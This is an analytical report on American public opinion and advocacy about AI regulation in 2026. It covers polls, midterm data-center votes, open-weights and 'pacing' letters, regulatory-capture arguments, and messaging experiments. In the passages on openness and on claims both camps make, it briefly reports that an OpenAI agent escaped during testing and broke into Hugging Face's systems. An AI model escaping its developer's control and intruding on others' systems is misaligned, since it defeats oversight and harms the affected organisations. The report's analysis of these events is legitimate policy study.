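A study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT compared Italians with people in neighbouring countries who had kept the service. National news leaves no such comparison group, because nearly everyone could hear it on the same day. But some surveys were under way when the news broke, so researchers could compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 3,424 adults for its environmental poll between July 6 and 24, which spans both Hugging Face's first announcement on July 16 and OpenAI's admission on July 21. Part of the Annenberg survey ran from July 7 to 19. Annenberg also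 has spring responses from nearly all of the same people, so researchers could compare how much views had changed among those who answered before and after July 16.

Such a comparison would be imperfect because people who answer a survey on the first day tend to differ from those who need three reminders, and it would capture only the first few days' reaction. It would still be more informative than any comparison between March and September, but nobody seems to have published one.

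### The November 2026 midterms

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted roughly 260,000 votes, 73 percent of them for restriction. Reason counts 41 measures and says the restrictive side lost two, probably because it defined "data center measure" differently. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn the rezoning of some 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

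Lundry also found more support for restricting data centers when the question was concrete. The restrictive side averaged 81 percent in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centers at all, and 51 percent in votes on measures that only set up a procedure, such as a hearing or township zoning. This agrees with the Stockton result, but the votes took place in different towns, and residents of a town facing a specific project may already have been angrier. There were also only five procedural measures.

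Towns usually hold such votes because a developer has a plan or residents have gathered signatures, so the towns that vote also aren't a random sample. National exit polls, which question people as they finish voting, are a better guide to the country. CBS News' exit poll found that 76 percent of respondents opposed a data center in their community, including 62 percent of Republicans. That figure is higher than the Annenberg center's 61 percent, but it isn't evidence of a further rise in opposition, because a quarter of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a new data center. Among those who took a side, 81 percent were opposed.

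It is much harder to establish whether this opposition changed anyone's vote for Congress. According to Lundry, 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but 90 percent said the same of government corruption and 89 percent of the cost of living. In the AP's voter survey, about one in four called AI data centers "crucial". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise describes them as a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial one. In a TrueDot.ai poll of 1,952 registered voters, 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues.

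TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains much of this spread. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent reported an influence. The 24-point gap is far beyond chance, and the question format must have caused it because the halves differed in nothing else. The gap can't be explained by who funded the poll, since both halves were in the same survey, though OpenAI paid for it and would presumably like data centers to matter little. The exit polls' question resembles the first format, so their 56 percent probably overestimates how many votes the issue influenced.

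CBS also reports that most voters who opposed a local data center chose Democrats, and CBS News (2026) found the same in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat from Jon Husted. We would expect this even if data centers hadn't changed any votes. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, everyone voting for their own party, and 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed, Democrats would get 58 percent of the opponents' votes. Most of the Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican.

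The candidates' results were mixed. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded political groups that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Yet Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, so that the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been the most likely to run such ads.

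Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claims that the members of Congress most in favour of speeding up AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87 percent) as AI "boosters". That supports the claim only if boosters made up a smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans lost all over the country that night, for reasons that included an unpopular president and a war with Iran.

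Lundry calls it an affordability election in which data centers were the one part of the financial pressure that people could see and vote against. TrueDot's figures support this. When asked what worried them about data centers, 23 percent of people chose higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water. Twenty-eight percent said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who said the data centers themselves had.

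But concern about AI itself was probably part of it, since safety rules for AI cut support for a local ban by 19 points in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Still, the ballot measures concerned buildings. No exit poll seems to have included questions about releasing a model's weights, testing models before release or slowing development, so the midterms provide almost no evidence that voters chose candidates based on those issues.

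### Three Mile Island and the attention cycle

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for a technology that lost public support after an accident. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and well over 100,000 people left the area. In CBS News and New York Times polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in April 1979. Approval fell to 34 percent in 1986, after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union.

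This shift is far larger than any that pollsters have recorded since the break-in at Hugging Face. But it is a before-and-after comparison, and the first two polls were nearly two years apart. *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. Public opinion alone also did not stop the building of reactors. American utilities had been cancelling orders for several years because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they expected and construction costs were rising sharply.

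In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs had already described how attention to such problems rises and falls. At first only experts and interested groups notice a problem, even if it is already serious. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people enthusiastically assume that someone can fix it quickly. In the third stage they learn what a solution would require, including what they would have to give up. Interest then declines as people grow discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes its place. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and laws created at the peak continue to have effects.

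Nuclear safety after 1979 fits the last stage fairly well. That year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants, and the institute kept operating for decades after news coverage faded. The bans and zoning rules that towns adopted in November 2026 may also stay in force after voters have turned to other issues.

American opinion on AI looks like the second stage of Downs's cycle. The third stage has hardly begun, since pollsters have yet to ask people what they would personally pay or give up for safer AI. Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the whole cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if the arrangements that caused it also benefited many people, and if it was too dull to stay in the news for long. The first two conditions describe AI in 2026 quite well, but the third doesn't. Nuclear reactor designs hardly change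 in a decade, while new and sometimes startling AI models come out every few weeks, and each could alarm the public again.

The comparison with nuclear power also fails in more important ways. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in a specific place, and people who lived nearby fled. The agent that broke into Hugging Face left nothing for television crews to film. Data centers do have neighbours, whose main complaint is a steady cost, and that may hold attention longer than an accident because the bill comes every month. Americans in 1979 could also oppose new reactors without giving up anything they used, since they still had electricity, whereas about half of adults now use AI every week. A government can shut down a reactor but can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so the public would have fewer remedies if it became alarmed late.

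Navigator's question could show whether Downs's argument holds for AI. If the share who put AI in their top five falls back towards 10 percent in 2027 while support for more regulation holds steady, attention will have faded without the public having been reassured. If the share stays near 21 percent without an election campaign to sustain it, AI will have become a lasting priority for a sizeable minority of Americans.

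## How do advocates on each side present their case?

Campaigners may describe the same chatbot as an early version of something that could kill everyone, a shared resource that a few companies want to restrict, a product that has already harmed children, or America's main advantage over China. Each description is a frame. In *Framing* (1993), the political scientist Robert Entman wrote that people frame an issue by selecting some parts of it and making them more prominent, in order to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A text need not contain all four, and leaving one out can help it gain support, since people who disagree about the remedy may still sign a statement that doesn't propose one.

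The table applies Entman's four parts to five campaigns. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement against superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter on open weights in July 2026. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models, argued for attending to present harms in March 2023. Leading the Future, a political fund that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others launched in August 2025, campaigns for faster AI development.

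| Campaign | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | AI could wipe out humanity | None given | The risk deserves as much attention as pandemics and nuclear war | None given |
| Superintelligence statement | People could lose their jobs, their freedom, control of the world or their lives | Companies are trying to build superintelligence | Nobody should build it without the public's consent | A ban until it is safe and the public wants it |
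| Open-weights letter | A few providers could control advanced AI | Reliance on closed models, and rules that would restrict the alternative | Everyone should share in the gains | Public investment and no "premature restrictions" |
| Gebru and colleagues | Companies exploit workers, take people's data and spread fake media | Decisions by the people who build and sell AI | Those people are responsible for the results | Rules on transparency and accountability |
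| Leading the Future | America could lose jobs and its lead in AI | Conflicting state laws and people who want to slow AI down | American workers deserve the benefits | One national set of rules |

### Warnings of catastrophe

The extinction statement is one 22-word sentence, so people who wanted a pause, a licensing agency or just more research could all sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a more demanding open letter, which urged every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed that letter and announced his own AI company within months. The letter (copy on Longterm Wiki) also covers more ground than the statement. It asks whether we should let machines spread propaganda and whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling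 ones", and it says "unelected tech leaders" should not decide. Someone who thought extinction far-fetched could still find a reason to sign it.

The institute's 2025 statement is narrower but stricter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Such a varied group can agree partly because people could keep using today's chatbots under the ban. The public buy-in condition also makes opinion polls relevant evidence, which helps explain why the institute released its own poll alongside the statement.

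PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants an international halt to the most powerful AI systems, uses flyers to persuade strangers in the street. One consists largely of quotations. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, warns that on the current path "we will eventually lose control". António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, says the loudest alarm comes from the people who designed the technology. The flyer shows who is worried but doesn't explain how a computer program might escape control. That is sensible for a leaflet, since most passers-by can't assess a technical argument but know what the United Nations is. However, the other side could also quote eminent researchers on a flyer, because experts' estimates of the danger vary enormously.

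ControlAI, a British nonprofit, briefs members of parliament one at a time and gives the public a ready-made message to send to their representatives. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

### Present harms and the case for speed

Gebru and her colleagues wrote their statement in response to the 2023 pause letter, and disagreed with it mainly about the source of the danger. They blamed companies that underpay data labelers, use artists' work without permission and flood the internet with synthetic text, rather than the letter's "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. They thought talk of a machine apocalypse was itself harmful, because it makes products sound more powerful than they are and draws attention away from the people who profit from them.

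Other groups concerned with present harms let the people affected speak. In September 2025 Megan Garcia told a Senate hearing about her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. Campaigners with such a witness can point to harm that has already happened, so they don't have to convince senators that a future system might be dangerous.

Despite their disagreements, safety groups and present-harm groups sometimes take the same side on legislation. In the summer of 2025, both opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

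Leading the Future wanted nearly the opposite. Its leaders said at the launch that a powerful opposing force wanted to slow AI down, deny American workers its benefits and create a patchwork of state rules. Part of the complaint about a patchwork is that a start-up may struggle to follow fifty different laws. But a single national law could be strict or lenient, so a voter can oppose the patchwork without supporting light regulation.

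People with no connection to the industry's campaigns also argue for lighter rules. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, tells legislators that a "light-touch" law could address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Londono adds that any stricter bill would have to survive a presidential veto. This is useful to a member of Congress who wants to pass something in 2027, but it doesn't bear on how much regulation would be best.

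### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The argument over open models intensified sharply after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Reports spread that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a week after the unveiling, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. According to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

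News reports disagree about whether OpenAI signed the letter because they describe different days. Constantin was right on Friday afternoon that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Lichtenberg (2026) noted the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already friendly to the letter. 杨 reported in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Altman said he wanted America to win in both open and proprietary AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had signed by Saturday. Google also signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

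The later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists both companies, along with Amazon and SpaceX, among more than 270 signatories as of August 3. Anthropic never signed, although Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in it or agreed to.

Signing the letter required little of OpenAI and Google. Signatories ask the government not to restrict open weights, without committing to release any themselves, and both companies still keep the weights of their best models private. The long list of names therefore shows how much of the industry opposes restrictions, which is a weaker position than believing the strongest models should be open.

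#### Openness as a route to safety

The signatories claim that openness could be among the best ways to make AI safe and secure, rather than arguing that the benefits of open weights are worth some danger. They give three main reasons.

Advocates of openness point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. In the recent break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the company didn't know whose agent was responsible until OpenAI came forward. But open weights would hardly have helped, because the agent escaped during OpenAI's own testing. Outsiders needed prompt disclosure of what was happening inside the lab.

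Advocates of openness also compare open models with open-source software, which many programmers can examine and repair. The comparison holds for finding flaws, since researchers do find weaknesses in downloaded models, but it is much less convincing for repairing them. A business running faulty web software wants the repaired version because it is the likely victim of the fault. A criminal running a model with weak safeguards wants to keep them weak, and releasing a better version doesn't change his copy.

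Finally, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For computer security, this is probably the best of the three reasons, because Hugging Face's staff needed an open model to investigate the break-in.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubted that the letter's optimism holds everywhere. In a reply that Anthropic published on July 27, he argued that biology may favour the attacker. Someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to buy, while making and distributing a defence would take years, even with an effort like America's crash programme for Covid vaccines. He didn't claim to know this for certain. He argued that it should be tested by developers before they release a model, "not assumed in advance", and he objected to the letter's optimism on those grounds.

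Both sides ask for testing, but they disagree about who should have to prove what. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", so a model would stay unrestricted until somebody showed that it did damage. Amodei wants the developer of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to look for dangers first. Waiting for a demonstration is reasonable when society can absorb and correct the harm, but if the harm is a pandemic, the demonstration itself would do great damage.

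#### The appeal to American leadership

The letter's title mentions American leadership, and the letter says the country's position will depend on "whether the United States builds a strong, open ecosystem" rather than on one frontier model. It describes AI spreading into farms, hospitals and small shops. It doesn't mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) observed. The omission was probably deliberate, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and mentioning China might make officials think first of restrictions.

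Shepard also points out that wider use of open models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips. The letter's requests would help its best-known signatories in other ways. The letter asks the government to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing power, which Nvidia supplies and Microsoft rents out. It also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Distillation lets developers catch up with the leading labs more cheaply.

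Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he was answering accusations of shielding Anthropic's business from competition. He did want tighter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests. All three measures have a security rationale, and the first two would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

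### Mozilla's argument about revoking access

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed the letter at the start, and a week later its chief technology officer directly challenged the usual safety case. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, recalls that Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", because nobody can monitor a released model or revoke access to it. Krikorian replies that a lab can cut off only its own customers, who use the model through its API under a contract, and he thinks the criminals and hostile states in Amodei's warnings "were never customers". Most developers of the strongest open models are outside the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts about two million open models. Closing American models would leave all of those available.

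However, attackers sometimes use closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic said it had closed the hackers' accounts, which it could do only because they were customers.

Krikorian has a stronger argument about what happens after a hacker loses his account. The hacker can download an open model, and if open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, closing the account denies him only a few months of progress. Safety advocates reply that those months are worth having, and that a developer who releases weights can never take them back. Mozilla conceded the second point when it signed a letter describing released weights as "beyond the original developer's control".

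Amodei and Krikorian are closer on a ban than their tone suggests. Amodei also thinks it would be pointless to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposes testing every sufficiently capable model before release, but admits that this would work only if it were global and included China. Krikorian's objection is strongest if China doesn't take part, because a testing rule that Moonshot ignored would delay American open models without affecting Kimi's successors.

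Krikorian also reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 percent of the revenue. By those figures, closed models earn roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work, so their owners have a lot to lose if customers switch. He notes that the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap, but adds that this isn't evidence of a conspiracy. Amodei's warning to Congress in 2023 came well before Kimi K3. Mozilla also has a stake, because it develops tools for people who build with open models.

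### From "pause" to "pacing"

On July 28, four days after the open-weights letter, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

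*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of names, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The number had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relays a count of signatories by company that uses LinkedIn's staff figures.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
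|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its DeepMind lab | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees didn't sign the statement. That is weak evidence of what they think, since many work in sales or support and may not have been asked, but the signatories clearly don't represent the industry's whole workforce. They do include very senior people, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

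The statement's wording explains much of this support. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, whereas earlier campaigners had asked for a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary". In Entman's terms, the cause the signatories chose was competitive pressure, which affects every company and country, so employees could sign without accusing their employers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

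Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, went through the statement clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it assumes that AI is a good thing that needs some care. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, since an official would think of today's hacking agents while many signatories would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. Thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was intentional but defended it, arguing that stronger words would have lost too many signatures. Both were describing the same trade-off, since a vague statement can show that many people are worried but not how worried they are or about what.

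OpenAI backed two letters in under a week, one opposing restrictions on open weights and one supporting the ability to slow AI down. These positions are compatible because a government could slow the training of new models and still let anyone publish old ones. Reporters who sort companies into a "safety" side and an "open" side will often misclassify OpenAI.

The word "pace" spread quickly. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 4, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to join "initiatives to pace the frontier" in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). The lawmakers were less cautious than the employees. They wrote that such initiatives were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and called the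 labs' recent incidents "a warning shot".

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei made his own appeal for a slower pace on September 12, and that the four biggest labs had endorsed one within nine hours. Republican leaders left the task to the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that making AI safe was their own corporate responsibility, and opposed a moratorium because of China. David Sacks, who had shaped the Trump administration's approach to AI, told Amodei to "go ahead", according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). At the end of the month the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

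On November 30 Amodei replaced the general appeal with a plan for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

- a wait before a company may use a new frontier model to build the next one, which Amodei suggested should last 60 to 90 days
- risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally
- compulsory testing, with a government power to block a release or even a training run
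- outside evaluators working inside the labs, much as bank examiners work inside banks
- limits that depend on what a model can do, and not on how much computing power went into it

Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, which conflicts with Leading the Future's wish for one national rulebook. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but named no government role or means of enforcement. Parekh thinks the power to block training that Amodei proposes is close to a licence to train, and finds it odd that it got so little attention.

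### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", economists' term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it and using them to keep competitors out. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks argued the plan consists of fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" and wouldn't work for the many small, customised models that businesses now run.

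Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If testing and audits cost $30 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.3 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 60 percent. The start-up would probably give up or sell itself to a larger company.

Anthropic's answer is to exempt small developers. In July Amodei had praised proposals to test only the most capable models and leave out those from start-ups and universities. VandeHei and Allen report a different reply from safety advocates, who have long warned that smaller models carry their own risks, especially when people can download them and remove the safeguards. Exempting small models would answer most of Sacks's objection but might leave a dangerous model outside the rules, while including them would impose the cost he warns about.

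A threshold based on capability doesn't remove the difficulty for long. Suppose the law covers any model that can find serious flaws in an operating system without help. In its first year it might apply to four companies. Cheaper models would later reach the same level, and hundreds of small businesses might be adapting one. The government could raise the threshold every year, which would spare those businesses but let the dangerous ability spread, or it could keep the threshold fixed and regulate them all. Neither Sacks's objection nor Amodei's plan, as reported, resolves this choice. A sensible compromise might be to make the original developer responsible for testing, since it has the money and the knowledge, and to require much less of businesses that adapt the model, although this is harder when the original developer is in China.

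It is also less obvious than Sacks suggests that the plan would favour Anthropic. The leading company would be the first to reach a threshold and have to wait, while its rivals kept training. But later arrivals would face requirements that the leader had helped write and already knew how to meet.

Critics on the left share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He would take the power to set the pace away from Amodei. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Among conservatives,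 Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei wants the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company.

So people can use the charge of regulatory capture to argue for weaker rules or tougher ones. The charge is a good reason to look closely at who wrote a proposal, but not to reject it, because a rule can benefit the public and still be profitable for its author. Airlines with good safety records, for example, also gain from inspections. Sacks has his own interests, since he is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in start-ups.

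### Claims that both camps make

Safety advocates and open-model advocates both say they want to keep AI safe, stop a few people from controlling it, and serve the national interest, so voters who care about these goals can't use them to choose a side.

Critics of open models fear that anyone can download one and nobody can withdraw it. Supporters of openness worry that a closed model could fail where outsiders can't see it, or while everyone depends on it. After July 2026, critics could point to Kimi K3, whose weights are permanently online, and supporters could point to the OpenAI agent that got loose in Hugging Face's systems.

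Advocates disagree more deeply about power. The open-weights signatories worry about "a few hands", meaning the leading labs. Amodei mainly fears an authoritarian government with the strongest AI, and he points out that such a government could train a model in secret and never release it. The 2023 pause letter expressed concern about technology executives, as open-model advocates do, but it called for stopping the executives' work, while open-model advocates want to give everyone a copy. Opponents of pacing fear yet another concentration of power, and thezvi reports that some denounced even the preparations for an international agreement as "tyranny". All of these dangers could be real, and a policy against one can make another worse, as when a government gains the power to block training in order to restrain the labs.

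National interest is the vaguest of the three claims. The open-weights signatories think America leads when the world builds on American models. Amodei thinks it leads by keeping advanced chips from China, and Johnson thinks it leads by refusing to slow down. Huang's company sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China, so the two men's appeals to national interest can't both become policy.

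Campaigners on both sides also use similar language because it is popular. Most Americans want safety, distrust AI companies and would like the country to stay ahead, so a campaign that stopped appealing to any of these views would give its opponents an advantage.

### Audiences, channels and money

What campaigners say depends heavily on their audience. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky called their 2025 book for the general public *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The letters sent to Washington in 2026 were all much less blunt, and the July statement by AI employees doesn't contain the word "extinction". Its signatories proposed something officials could do now without stopping anything.

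In June, Amodei took yet another approach with policymakers. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the speed of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. The comparison flatters lawmakers a little, since Treebeard is wise and eventually joins the fight, but some have tired of hearing from AI executives at all. By October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the executives as a political liability, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

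Krikorian wrote mainly for developers. He advises them to build on open versions of the software that surrounds a model, store an application's memory in a portable form, keep a second model ready in case a supplier changes its terms, and support open models from several regions. To illustrate his view that power is moving to the surrounding software, he imagines the same open model running a nurse's advice line and a telephone scam. None of this would mean much to the average voter, who doesn't choose a software supplier. Open-model advocates seem to have made far less effort to address the public than safety campaigners have. Huang's post reached millions, but it linked to a policy letter meant for Washington.

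Protesters need a simpler message. In June 2025 several dozen PauseAI supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise about publishing safety tests. That September Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and demanded that the company stop developing powerful AI. Few people saw either event in person, so the protesters depended on reporters and social media to reach the public. Film can reach a wider audience. In *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas in March 2026, the director questions both pessimists and optimists about the world his child will grow up in.

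Election advertising may not mention AI at all. A group allied with Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, over his former employer Palantir's work for the immigration authorities. The attack suited a Democratic primary, where voters dislike those authorities. People with a view on AI regulation can therefore spend money to influence an election without voters learning what that view is, and the result is almost no evidence of what voters think of AI.

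Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others. Brockman, who gave as an individual, also co-wrote OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence. Andreessen Horowitz also signed the open-weights letter. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies and investors would both gain from the policies they pay to promote.

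Safety nonprofits don't sell models, but they have interests too. They depend on donors who believe the danger is serious, and would lose support if the danger seemed small. Some of their money has ties to the AI industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. That same year, Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum network, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, so it can campaign for a long time without other donors' approval.

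American law makes some of this spending much easier to trace than the rest. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, but must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Two nonprofits generally don't have to report theirs: Public First Action, and Build American AI, which Leading the Future's backers created to advertise for a national AI law. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic announced it.

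## Do these messages change minds?

Messages about AI can change how worried people are, at least for a few minutes, but they do less to change which laws people support. Hardly any studies have measured whether these messages make AI a higher priority for people or lead them to act. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments comparing people who saw different messages. Most participants were Americans taking online surveys.

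### The distraction argument

Like Gebru and her colleagues, the editors of *Nature* think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Their 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", is quoted and answered in *Big bang, low bar*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. Critics believe first that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and then that these effects distract people from present harms. The paper doubts the first step, because ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and the investment may then have made people worry about extinction. It also questions whether more investment must mean less attention to present harms.

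In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the narrower claim that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

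Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted *P*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

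| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
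| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the largest clear effect was only 7 percent of the answer scale's range. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, no matter what they had read.

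The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment. Reading about human extinction may make biased hiring software seem less serious. But the larger third experiment didn't repeat this result, and the simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so we should expect a few odd results.

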